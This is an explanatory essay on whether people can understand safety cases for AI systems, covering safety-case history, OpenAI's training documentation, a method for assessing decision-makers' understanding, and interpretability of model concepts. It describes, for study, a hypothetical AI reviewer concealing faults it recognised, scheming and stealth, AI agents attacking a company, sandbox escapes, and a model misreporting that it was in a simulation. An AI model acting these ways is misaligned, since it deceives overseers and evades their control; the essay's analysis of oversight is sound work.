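# Can people understand the safety evidence for AI systems whose concepts exceed their own?

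## Safety cases and the people they must convince

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, military aircraft and oil platforms. Since about 2024, researchers and companies have been adapting the practice to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. The people a safety case has to convince must be able to follow it. That may be hard with AI models, because some of the evidence concerns patterns inside the model that nobody has a word for.

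Safety cases began in Britain. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace them to the nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Other industries followed after their own disasters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists the explosions at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 and on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. High-rise housing is the latest British industry to adopt safety cases, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

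Safety cases spread as regulators changed how they worked. Regulators had written detailed rules and checked that companies complied. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets a goal, and the company chooses how to meet it and argues that it has. The reasoning is that the company knows its technology best and that written rules lag behind it. This reasoning fits AI well, but the approach is harder for the regulator, who must judge an argument instead of working through a checklist. Habli and colleagues also concede that industries adopt safety cases because they look sensible, without conclusive evidence that they improve safety.

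A safety case has three parts, which engineers call claims, argument and evidence. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) mentions a fear that can illustrate all three, that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. The claim is that it cannot. The argument is that the core, by design, holds too little fissile material for a nuclear explosion. The evidence would be the records of the design and the fuel. Anyone who doubts the claim can see what to challenge. A full case contains many claims, which its writers break into smaller ones until each branch ends in evidence.

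The argument in a safety case explains why the evidence bears on the claim, and it is easy to leave out. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found that one published framework for frontier AI puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between. The reader has to guess the connection.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a "measured" claim, such as "We ran this demanding kind of software test and found no errors," from a "useful" one, such as "The program has no unreachable code." A reader needs a theory of the test to infer the second from the first. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers mostly lack such theories for AI models.

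### Compelling, comprehensible and valid

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) repeats the definition of a safety case from the ministry's safety standard, which requires the argument and evidence to amount to a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case". *RA1205 Issue 8*, the regulation for British military aircraft, uses the same three adjectives. Each adjective rules out a different kind of failure.

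Validity concerns the structure of the argument and requires the conclusion to follow from the claims beneath it. Bloomfield and Rushby set a strict standard in which the smaller claims at every step must together entail the larger one, and assessors should be unable to conceive of new information that would change their verdict. Validity does not depend on having a reader, so a computer-generated proof can be valid even if it is too long for anyone to read.

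A compelling safety case has to be strong enough to persuade someone who starts out sceptical, but weak cases also persuade people, especially those who already want to believe the system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards of making safety cases. They propose writing doubts into the case as claims, called defeaters, and finishing only when its writers have refuted each one or openly accepted it as a remaining risk. They also want assessors to ask how much each piece of evidence adds to what they already believed, and whether it would fit the opposite claim just as well. The official review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan warned of safety cases that had become paperwork exercises and did little for safety.

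A safety case needs to be comprehensible, which means more than clearly written, so that people can check whether it is valid and whether it should convince them. A reader who cannot follow an argument cannot tell whether it is valid. If such a reader is convinced anyway, it is for some other reason, perhaps the authors' reputation or the length of the document.

The ministry's definition leaves open who must be able to understand the case. Hardly any airline passenger could follow the safety case for an autopilot, but nobody thinks it has failed for that reason, because some specialist can follow each part. What it means to understand evidence determines how much understanding is enough, and whether a group can have it when no single member does.

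Not every version of the definition requires a safety case to be comprehensible. Habli and colleagues quote a wording of the UK Ministry of Defence's standard in which the argument is merely "intended to justify" that the system is acceptably safe. The definition that Feakins and colleagues quote from *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) cites the ministry but omits "compelling", "comprehensible" and "valid". *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), defines a safety case as one showing that the probability of a catastrophe during a period of deployment stays below a threshold, for example 0.1%. These shorter wordings may be harmless abbreviations, but a developer who worked from them could submit a case that no assessor can follow and claim to have met the definition.

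### Who reads the case

Four parties have a stake in a safety case. The developer builds the system and writes the case. An assessor examines the case and reports on whether it holds. A decision-maker accepts or rejects it and is accountable for the result. The public bears the risk. Habli and colleagues include the public in the audience for AI safety cases, alongside regulators, engineers, lawyers and managers.

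Developers, assessors, decision-makers and the public need different things from a safety case. It is most useful to developers early, when it can help them find mistakes that are still easy to fix. Assessors need the raw evidence and enough freedom to look for what the developer left out. Decision-makers need to know what the approval is based on. Bloomfield and Rushby say that people who deploy a system want some idea of why it is safe, and in what environment, as well as the verdict. Members of the public will rarely read any of this, but they need reasons that they, or somebody acting for them, could dispute.

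Few people outside the assessor's office read the full case. The ministry distinguishes the safety case, which gathers all the safety information on a project, from the safety case report, which summarises its arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise expect the evaluators to write a short "sentencing statement" for users. So the decision-maker usually relies on the assessor's grasp of the details, and the public relies on both of them. This arrangement has worked for aircraft, but it assumes that whoever writes the summary can explain the case in words its readers already understand.

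### Safety cases at AI developers

*Safety cases for frontier AI* says that, at a minimum, developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The UK government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both included them in their safety frameworks.

OpenAI extended the idea to training after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, states that no frontier reinforcement-learning run should continue without "structured safety documentation". (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and whatever earns a high score is strengthened.) The company did not claim to have full safety cases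 yet, calling them an "aspirational north star", and admitted that new complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. Given the September caveat, the term may be used more loosely there than in a nuclear licence.

Feakins and colleagues had complained that AI safety cases focus on the moment of deployment and neglect decisions made during development. OpenAI's September guidelines have the opposite gap. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes, they cover reinforcement-learning training but not deployment.

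The guidelines also assign the roles of developer, first critic and decision-maker, all to people at the same company. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a member of another team writes a dissent report looking for flaws in the documentation, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run.

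That November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff assess its safety work from inside the company. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of the work as "complementing our safety cases". Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Goodfire analyses what goes on inside the models.

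These assessors have limited access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, which could leave the public with a conclusion but not the evidence for it. A company can fix all of this by opening its files, but an assessor with full access could still find evidence she did not know how to interpret.

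### What there is to read inside a model

Assessors of conventional software can examine a specification and code that somebody wrote for a reason. Models that learn from data provide neither. Bloomfield and Rushby observed in 2024 that assessors therefore fall back on testing these models from the outside, including by red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to provoke bad behaviour, and judged that such methods deliver "very low confidence". According to Clymer and colleagues, a developer can argue that a model is safe while it is too weak to cause a catastrophe or its surroundings keep it in check. For stronger models, the developer will have to argue that the model can be trusted. One version of that argument depends on whether the model "knows" its actions are safe, by which they mean that it represents this internally.

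A language model is a neural network, which is a very long chain of arithmetic. Training sets the network's weights, often many billions of numbers. The model converts each fragment of input text into a list of numbers. Successive layers transform these lists, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next fragment. The numbers in between, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay the same.

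Anyone with full access to the model can read each activation exactly. What it means is another matter, because a single number seldom stands for anything by itself. A representation is a pattern across many activations that carries information about something, for instance that a bracket in a piece of code is still open. In the simplest case the pattern is a direction. Write the activations at one layer as a list h₁, h₂, …, h_d, choose a fixed number v for each, and add up the products:

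s = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_d h_d

If the score s is high whenever a bracket is open and low whenever none is, the direction v tracks open brackets.

Interpretability researchers look for such representations and try to work out what the model does with them. They check whether the score predicts the feature on text they did not use to find the direction. They also shift the activations along v to see whether the output changes, because a pattern can carry information that the rest of the network does not use.

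Here, a model concept is a distinction that the model represents internally and uses in its computation. People have a word for some of these distinctions, such as "open bracket", but may not have one for others.

Concepts belong to an ontology, the set of objects, properties and relations that a person or a model uses to represent the world. A process engineer's ontology of a plant contains valves, sensors and alarms, and relations such as one tank feeding another. A model that learned from code and text may represent the same plant with different concepts, perhaps only some of which people could learn.

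### An example: the chemical plant

Suppose a company runs a chemical plant where control software keeps temperature and pressure within limits. Engineers revise the software often. The company wants an AI model to review each revision before anyone installs it and to report every fault, since an unreported fault could release gas over nearby houses. The safety case for using the model includes the claim that the model does not conceal faults it has recognised.

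Ordinary testing cannot settle the claim. The engineers plant known faults in old code, and the model reports most of them. When a report omits a fault, the engineers can't tell from the report whether the model failed to detect the fault or represented it internally and left it out. The distinction matters because the company can compensate for an inattentive reviewer by adding another one, but a reviewer that withholds what it has found may do so where the damage would be worst. The two cases differ in the model's activations, so the developer examines those.

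Its researchers find a direction whose score predicts the omissions. In new tests on faulty code, the score is high when the model's report leaves out a fault that the model describes correctly when asked about that line, and low when the report is complete. When the researchers lower the score, the reports include the missing faults.

They cannot agree on what to call it. "Intent to conceal" fits many of the reviews, but the score also rises on some sound code, where there is nothing to conceal. "Someone else will catch this" and "not worth mentioning" each explain some of those cases but not others.

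The developer records in the safety case that, throughout a long trial at the plant, the score stayed below the level at which omissions begin. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, this is a measured claim, and the sentence about concealment is the useful claim. Inferring the useful claim from the measured one requires a theory of what the score tracks, which nobody has.

The assessor can rerun the statistics and confirm that they are sound, but without knowing what the score tracks, she cannot say whether it would still give warning on a kind of fault, or a chemical process, that the trial did not include. The plant's manager, who has to decide, receives a graph whose vertical axis has no agreed label. People living nearby receive only the sentence about concealment. It uses "conceal" and "recognised", which are words for things that people do, and the residents cannot find out how well either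 word fits what the system does.

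## What it means to understand safety evidence

The assessor in the chemical-plant example can check the evidence about the score, but she does not understand it. Understanding a piece of safety evidence means being able to use it to work out what it does and does not support, predict what would change if the circumstances changed, and revise one's view when new facts come in. People easily mistake other things for this ability, such as knowing that a claim is true, being persuaded of it, or being able to repeat an explanation.

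A person can know a fact in isolation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of someone who knows that it is raining from looking outside, without knowing what causes rain or when it will stop. The plant's manager could know in this way that the AI model does not conceal faults, if that is true and a reliable assessor has told her. She would not know whether it stayed true after the developer retrained the model. Grimm (2006), however, defends the view in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge* that understanding is a kind of knowledge. Even on that view, understanding would require the manager to know why the model does not conceal faults, not just that it doesn't.

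Persuasion is an even poorer guide to whether someone understands. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel warned in 1966 that a bad explanation can fully satisfy the person who asked for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

A person may be able to repeat an explanation without being able to use it. Psychologists have found that people believe they understand a complex system until they try to explain it step by step, an error called the illusion of explanatory depth. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) worries that reviewers of safety cases make the same error when a document is familiar and easy to read.

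### Elgin's account

Bloomfield builds on the work of the philosopher Catherine Elgin. Her *Models in Scientific Understanding* defines understanding a topic as endorsing, on reflection, an interconnected network of commitments. A commitment is anything a person is prepared to reason and act on, such as a claim, an assumption or a model. The network must be based on fact and respond to evidence, and the person must be able to draw nontrivial conclusions from it. It must also be in reflective equilibrium, which means that each commitment is reasonable in light of the others and the whole is at least as reasonable as any available alternative.

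Samples connect facts to the network. A swatch in a fabric catalogue both has a colour and stands for it, and a test result can stand for a system's behaviour in the same way. Bloomfield calls a coherent account without such samples a delusion. The plant's developer has the opposite problem, many samples but no account, which Bloomfield says gives no understanding.

Elgin does not require every commitment to be true. In *True Enough* (2017), she points out that scientists use models they know to be false, and expect to replace them with better models, not with the plain truth. She calls a simplification a felicitous falsehood when its inaccuracy helps people see something real. Her example in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022) is water dripping from a tap. To explain how a drop breaks off, physicists treat the water as a vertical line and ignore gravity. Both assumptions are false,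 but together they let physicists explain why different liquids have the same shape at the breaking point. A complete description of each drop would obscure that pattern. By the same reasoning, an assessor need not follow every activation in an AI model to understand the model.

*Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* defends a more cautious reading of Elgin, in which the falsehoods are useful tools but do not provide understanding by themselves. The difference is small for a safety case, because on either reading someone has to show that the inaccuracy is harmless for the purpose at hand. Physicists can show this when they treat gas molecules as perfect spheres, because the molecules' real shapes don't affect the behaviour they want to explain.

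At the chemical plant, "intent to conceal" might be a felicitous falsehood. People could use the phrase without believing that the model has intentions, as long as it led them to expect the right things of the model's reports. But the researchers cannot explain the reviews that the phrase does not fit, so they cannot say in which cases it would start to mislead people.

### Why a good document is no longer enough

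A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, since they could hardly have written it otherwise. It is weaker evidence when the writers are in a hurry or an AI system drafts the text. Bloomfield borrows the term "epistemic debt" from research on programmers who use AI assistants, where it refers to software that does more and more while the programmers' ability to correct and maintain it does not keep up.

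*People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, an earlier talk by Bloomfield (2025), distinguishes engineers who produce a good case because they struggled with it from those who produce one despite the struggle. Automation helps the second group, but it may deprive the first of the work through which they came to understand the system. Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to find flaws in the claims of one project report. They found similar core risks but missed the flaw he considered most important, identifying only its general class. He also noted that using them could displace thinking and was "somewhat addictive". Newer models would probably find more of the flaws, making it more tempting to leave the thinking to them.

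Bloomfield's remedy is for people to claim understanding explicitly, support the claim with evidence and leave it open to challenge, as they do with other claims in a safety case. He generalises a principle from British nuclear regulation: whoever decides should understand the risks well enough to make a valid decision and accept responsibility for it.

He adds the political philosopher Hannah Arendt's warning that people's first impulse is to force an unprecedented event into old categories, and that they begin to understand it only when they resist doing so. The plant's researchers would be giving in to this impulse if they settled on "intent to conceal" because they needed a label for the safety case.

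### A method for assessing understanding

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues turned these ideas into a procedure in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026). It starts with an existing safety case and a named person who will answer for the decision. Specialists then write an Understanding Basis, which explains why the understanding in the case is good enough for this decision. They check that the argument is coherent and supported by evidence, judge whether each simplification is true enough, and compare the case with what people in other fields know.

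The decision-maker responds with a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case about herself. Its main claim is that she understands enough to make the decision. If she finds a gap in her understanding, the specialists may revise their document, or she may record why she can rely on someone else. If neither happens, she withholds the decision.

Her statement covers the safety justification (the claims, argument and evidence), the system in its setting, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for facing this decision instead of another. Barrett and colleagues treat the last as a necessary condition, because a person can understand everything else and still answer the wrong question. For example, the plant's manager might understand the case for an AI reviewer without noticing that a second human reviewer would solve the problem with less risk.

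The decision-maker has to show five abilities for each of these four objects. The table shows how they apply to the safety justification at the chemical plant.

| Ability | What the decision-maker can do | At the chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the main claims follow from the evidence | Say how a low score supports the claim about concealment |
| Explain | Retell the argument in her own words, including to a challenger | Tell residents what the model's reports can and cannot guarantee |
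| Predict | Say how the case would change if the system, its use or the evidence changed | Say what happens to the claim if the plant starts making a new chemical |
| Challenge | Find plausible flaws, including simplifications that carry too much weight | Point out that the score also rises on sound code |
| Revise | Say how the case would have to change to support the decision, and whether that is feasible | Propose a narrower use for the model |

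The manager could learn to challenge and revise the case, but she cannot do what the first row requires, because the theory she would need does not exist.

No decision-maker can reconstruct every part of a large safety case. Barrett and colleagues therefore let her choose, for each part, between direct grasp and warranted deference. She has direct grasp of a part if she can reconstruct, explain and defend it herself. With warranted deference, she relies on someone else's grasp of the part, but knows its role in the case and has defensible grounds for her trust. She labels each part accordingly, so that an auditor can see which parts she understands herself and which she takes on trust.

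Deferring to someone on part of the evidence works only if they understand that part. The plant's manager can defer to the assessor on the statistics, but she has no person to defer to on what the score means. Whether an AI system could fill that role is a separate question.

She also keeps a register of what she does not understand. For each entry, she records how well she understands it (not at all, only its role, partially or fully) and whether the decision depends on understanding it. If the decision does depend on it, she has to learn what she is missing, defer to someone with good reason, or decline to decide. Otherwise, she can leave it as it is.

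People who do not understand something may be unable to tell whether a decision depends on it. When Barrett and colleagues tried the method, one team member recorded understanding only the role of the AI model's internal architecture, judged that the decision depended only on its results, and ended the entry with "IIUC" ("if I understand correctly").

### Exposing false understanding

People cannot trust the feeling of understanding, so Barrett and colleagues add exercises that someone with a shallow grasp should fail, an approach they call "designed friction". The decision-maker rewrites part of the formal argument as a plain narrative, defends the case without automated help, and examines a plausible automated argument that contains a logical flaw.

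Other exercises are more like an examination. An expert plants two or three errors in an analysis for her to find, without telling her how many. He also withholds a set of hypothetical changes to the system until the test, so that she has to predict their effects instead of recalling them. She then explains the system to a colleague without notes and takes 15 minutes of questions. To pass, she must answer without simply citing the case, and the colleague must be able to restate the hazards correctly afterwards.

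Someone who had merely memorised the document would struggle with these exercises. But the exercises are less useful when the examiner also lacks the relevant concepts, because examiners can mark a prediction only if they can find out the right answer, and can plant only the kinds of error they would recognise.

The exercises also guard against documents that are too neat. Barrett and colleagues use the term "pathological coherence" for a case that is coherent because its writers have suppressed whatever did not fit. They tell reviewers to check for awkward facts that are missing, dissenting expert views that the writers have smoothed away, and doubts that appear in one section but do not affect the conclusion. Reviewers should also ask whether the case works only because the writers drew the boundary of the system too narrowly. If the decision-maker feels uneasy without knowing why, she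 treats the unease as a reason to search further.

Elgin thinks it is hard to make a false account coherent. In a passage that Bloomfield quotes, she argues that when people confabulate a consistent story, their beliefs don't match their beliefs about those beliefs. This mismatch gives little protection to readers of a safety case, because they see only the finished account and can't tell what its writers believe.

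### The RobotCorp trial

Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people. For 12 weeks, a team of four played the specialists and the decision-maker, with help from a research lead and the method's developer. In the scenario, RobotCorp's chief executive wants to use an AI coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 model. The team began with Google DeepMind's published 2025 safety argument that the model lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by scheming. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that conflict with those of the people the model works for.

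RobotCorp could not adopt this argument as it stood, which covered use inside Google under Google's own oversight. An earlier review led by Barrett had assumed that "severe harm" meant more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million or a single death. The argument also treated an AI model's stealth as equivalent to human stealth, which is a familiar idea, but nobody had shown that AI stealth works the same way. The team checked whether that step and three others were felicitous falsehoods, and none were. Three lacked enough evidence, and the team had already replaced the fourth.

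The team narrowed the plan to a coding agent for product developers. They added independent checks on its code and gave the robots physical limits that the code could not override. They still had no evidence that the new controls would work, so they postponed the decision on deployment. RobotCorp would first decide whether to pay for developing the controls and gathering the evidence.

Barrett and colleagues count this change as their main finding, because trying to justify their understanding had improved both the system and the decision. The new decision is more sensible, but the trial cannot show how much the method contributed, because no second team worked on the same problem with an ordinary safety case. Without the method, a competent engineer might still have rejected the DeepMind argument as soon as she read that it applied only inside Google.

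The trial provides even less evidence about whether the method can measure personal understanding, because the team designed the tests but never ran them. Barrett and colleagues report tests for all five abilities and all four objects, although the entry for revising the safety justification reads "Test not yet developed". Each team member took one object, so nobody had to understand all four together, as a real decision-maker would have to.

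Drafting the statements did make members admit to gaps in their understanding of work they had helped produce. The safety case aimed to show that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months was below 1 in 10,000. One member wrote that they did not understand at all where that figure came from, and that the decision depended on it. Another became wary because the argument seemed so complete, and wrote that a well-built argument can make people feel they understand it before they do. In its own review, the team entered "None identified" under pathological coherence.

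### How much understanding is enough

Barrett and colleagues assume, but don't argue, that nobody can make a well-justified decision for or against deploying a frontier AI model without sufficient understanding. If "sufficient" just means as much as a justified decision needs, the premise is true by definition. The five abilities make it a substantive claim, because an examiner could use them to find that a particular decision-maker lacks sufficient understanding.

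A driver can justifiably rely on her fuel gauge without knowing how it works, which seems to be a counterexample. Barrett and colleagues could reply that she knows what the gauge is for and that mechanics understand it, so her trust is warranted deference, which they count as a form of understanding. But many people would still call her trust justified if no mechanic understood the gauge either and it had simply been right for years. Defenders of the premise would have to explain why a good enough record can never justify trust by itself.

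The premise also seems too strong for decisions against deployment. The plant's manager can justify rejecting the AI model by pointing out that nobody knows what the score means. She has to understand why that matters, but she doesn't have to know what the score means herself.

Barrett and colleagues set no general threshold for sufficiency. Some of their draft tests have pass marks, such as five correct or well-reasoned predictions out of six, but they do not derive these from the size of the risk. They expect more detailed argument and stronger evidence when an error would be worse. The standard also depends on how much people can find out. If people can test a system, they can measure how far a simplification departs from the truth. Nobody has built the superintelligence in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), so people can only argue about how accurate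 a simplification of it is.

The definitions of direct grasp and warranted deference suggest a minimum standard for understanding a safety case. Somebody must directly grasp every part of the case that the decision depends on. The decision-maker must know which parts those are, why she trusts the people who grasp them, and what would follow if one of them were wrong. A group can therefore understand a safety case that no member could reconstruct alone, provided one person can see how the parts fit together.

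A chief executive could meet this standard for a conventional system even if she couldn't check the statistics herself. Her difficulty is that she may rely on a long chain of people, deferring to a technology chief, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. Each may have good reasons to trust the next, even though nobody checks whether the engineers understand the system. Barrett and colleagues leave open what would show that such a chain is sound. They concede that the usual justification for deference, competence in the field, is weaker for systems in which nobody has yet developed expertise.

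They also remark that an inability to understand highly advanced AI "may itself be a useful thing to understand". Knowing this is more useful when it is specific. If the plant's manager hears only that nobody understands the model, she can do little except refuse to use it. If she hears that nobody knows what the score tracks, and that the claim about concealment depends on it, she can look for a decision that doesn't rely on that claim. She could keep the engineers' full review and use the model only to find additional faults. If the model then concealed a fault, the plant would be no worse off than without the model, as long as the engineers did not become less careful because they expected it to catch what they missed.

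This approach works only if people understand the safeguards better than they understand the model. Barrett and colleagues doubt that they always will, since AI systems have already broken out of sandboxes, the sealed computing environments built to contain them. An engineer can check a pressure-relief valve without knowing anything about AI, but she can't be as sure of a software barrier, because the model may find a way through it that she hasn't thought of.

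## How a model's concepts can exceed human concepts

The researchers at the chemical plant found a direction inside the model that predicts its omissions, but none of the names they tried fitted it. They may not have found the right words yet, or the model may use a concept that they don't have. In 2022, Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google, pictured the second possibility as two overlapping sets, M for the concepts a machine has and H for the concepts people have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues use her picture in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) to separate what both know (M ∩ H), what only people know (H − M) and what only the machine knows (M − H). They object that interpretability researchers have mostly tried to fit M into the overlap.

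The conceptual gap is M − H, where H is the set of concepts held by the people judging the model. People do not all have the same concepts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that concepts vary across cultures and languages, so even a human-like concept in a model may be unfamiliar to some people. The plant's engineers might recognise a concept that the assessor does not.

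Concepts that humans and models seem to share may not match exactly either. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, mention the "sentiment neuron", a single activation that tracks fairly well whether a text is favourable. They prefer to label it "sentiment" with a small M attached, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. Like any simplification, a human concept is adequate if people who rely on it for a safety decision can correctly predict the model's behaviour in the situations the decision covers.

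### Three grades of gap

Some model concepts have no name in human language, but people can describe them fully in words they already have, although the description may be long. For example, Dutch speakers have the word "gezelligheid" for warmth and cosiness in company, which English speakers have to spell out. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may be possible for any concept, but think it would often be too cumbersome to use. A person with no word for "house" would have to describe one at every mention, which would make it hard to talk about houseboats.

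People can learn other concepts only with training. A description may help, but they also need examples, practice and correction, as chess players do when learning to see threats on the board. Schut and colleagues used positions to try to teach four grandmasters concepts from the chess program AlphaZero, and the grandmasters got better at finding its moves. A beginner might have learned nothing from the same positions. The researchers chose grandmasters because the concepts might be in their "zone of proximal development", the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner can do with help but not alone.

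The third grade is a concept that no description or training could convey to any human. Nobody has confirmed an example, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because a better teacher might still manage to convey the concept.

The plant's researchers could test for the first two grades. They could describe the score as fully as possible and ask engineers to use the description to predict scores for new reviews. If that failed, they could show the engineers hundreds of scored reviews and test them again. A second failure would prove only that these engineers had not learned the concept from this training.

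### Complexity and secrecy

People can fail to follow a machine even when it uses no unfamiliar concepts. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge people don't have. Early chess engines relied on computing power. They used human ideas about chess but examined far more variations than any player could. A grandmaster could understand each step of such a calculation but couldn't work through all of them.

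The same may be true of neural networks. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) reports that Olah, an interpretability researcher, believed people could turn a network into code they could understand, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Such a network would be complex, but people would have the concepts needed to understand it.

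Secrecy is a different problem, in which a model represents something familiar to people, such as a fault in a valve controller, but does not report it. Better access to the model's internal state could reveal the fault, and people would understand it at once.

A conceptual gap would remain even if people had enough time to work through a model's complexity and the model reported honestly. It can be hard to tell whether a problem comes from complexity, secrecy or a conceptual gap. In 2026 Anthropic investigated cyberattacks in which its model Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, although it had strong evidence that it had reached the real internet. Analysis of its activations gave weak evidence that some statements by Anthropic's models were more confident than their internal states. The concepts "real", "simulated" and "unsure" describe these findings well enough,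 without the need to infer an alien notion of reality.

### Locating without interpreting

In *Xeno-Interpretability* (September 2026), Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn against that inference, even though they suspect that models do have concepts people lack. They call these xeno-representations and propose a way to look for them. They treat which representation researchers are studying and what it represents as separate questions.

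Researchers can answer the first question with a procedure for finding the representation, measuring it and changing it. Let Z be the quantity they measure inside the model, and Y some behaviour they can observe. They set Z to its usual value z, then shift it by an amount δ, and check whether the behaviour changes:

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

The "do" means researchers intervene on the model instead of waiting for Z to vary on its own. Since any large disturbance may change the output, they also shift the activations by the same amount in random directions for comparison. They then repeat the test on new data. None of this requires knowing what Z represents. The chemical plant's researchers have already done much of this, and they can refer to their score precisely without being able to say what it means.

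Pierucci and colleagues would count a representation as a candidate for a concept people lack if researchers can find it reliably, if changing it affects the model's computation or behaviour, and if it stays stable while attempts to interpret it give weak or unstable results. The last condition is the weakest, because labels would also fit only some of the time if the representation mixed two ordinary concepts, such as "someone else will catch this" and "not worth mentioning". Networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, so researchers should expect such mixtures and would have to rule them out before concluding that they had found a concept people lack.

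The paper's examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical, and some don't need a new concept. The "echoid", for instance, makes distant words more likely to share some feature of spelling, which Pierucci and colleagues admit can be "completely described in human terms". A possibility further from human concepts is a set of apparently unrelated internal states that the model treats as interchangeable. Researchers could show this by swapping one state for another, and still not know what the states have in common.

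Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers keep finding familiar concepts in models because their methods select for them. To train a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept off the activations, researchers need examples that people have labelled. Even when researchers search without labels, they usually judge the result by whether they can name it. This is a good reason not to treat the familiar concepts found so far as a complete list, but it is not evidence that unfamiliar ones exist.

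### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that a model has more possible internal distinctions than people can describe. It has six steps:

1. At a given point in its computation, a model's internal state is a list of activations, z = (z₁, …, z_m). Call the set of all possible states 𝒵.
2. A property of these states is any subset of 𝒵. "A bracket is open" picks out one subset, and a random scatter of states is another.
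3. A description is a finite string of symbols, whether words, formulas or code. All such strings can go into a single numbered list.
4. Each description picks out at most one property, so the properties people can describe also fit into a numbered list.
5. Activations are real numbers, so 𝒵 is infinite.
6. By a theorem of the mathematician Georg Cantor, an infinite set has too many subsets for any numbered list.

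It follows that some properties have no description. Cantor proved that no list can contain every property. Given any list of properties P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, take a different state for each, z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, and define a new property that holds of each state exactly when the property with the same number does not. The new property differs from P₁ at z₁, from P₂ at z₂, and so on, so it is not on the list.

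The mathematics is sound, but it would apply equally to a thermometer whose mercury could stand at any real-numbered height. There are more sets of heights than descriptions, but this doesn't mean the thermometer has concepts beyond human understanding. Most subsets of 𝒵 are arbitrary and not useful to a model. Pierucci and colleagues say this too, and they leave the question of which distinctions trained models use to experiment.

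The argument also addresses the wrong gap, because the chemical plant's researchers can already describe the score. They lack an interpretation of it, and counting descriptions cannot show whether one exists. Any representation that researchers can locate with a written procedure has a finite description, namely the procedure. One of the argument's examples of a describable property is the set of states in which a direction associated with refusing requests exceeds a threshold, and the same kind of formula describes the plant's score exactly.

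Step 5 fails for real computers, which store each activation with limited precision. If there are N possible states, there are 2^N properties, and people could in principle describe each one by listing the states that have it. The remaining gap is in the length of the descriptions. Suppose a model had just four activations, each with 65,536 possible values. A table describing one property, with one bit for every state, would fill about 2.3 million terabytes, and almost no property of these states has a description much shorter than that.

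A trained model can use hardly any of the possible distinctions. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each fits into 0.2 terabytes, and the weights, together with a little code, describe every distinction the model draws in its own computation, so its distinctions are among the few with comparatively short descriptions. But 0.2 terabytes of numbers is still useless to an assessor, who needs to know whether a much shorter description exists in terms she knows or could learn.

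### Could a concept be beyond any human?

Long before language models existed, philosophers disagreed about whether some concepts could be beyond human understanding. In his 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Donald Davidson argued that the idea of a language people could never translate makes no sense. If people could not interpret any of a creature's noises, they would have no grounds for calling them a language. To interpret most of the noises, they would have to assume that the creature was right about most things. Where translation still failed, they could not be certain whether the creature had a different concept or only a different belief.

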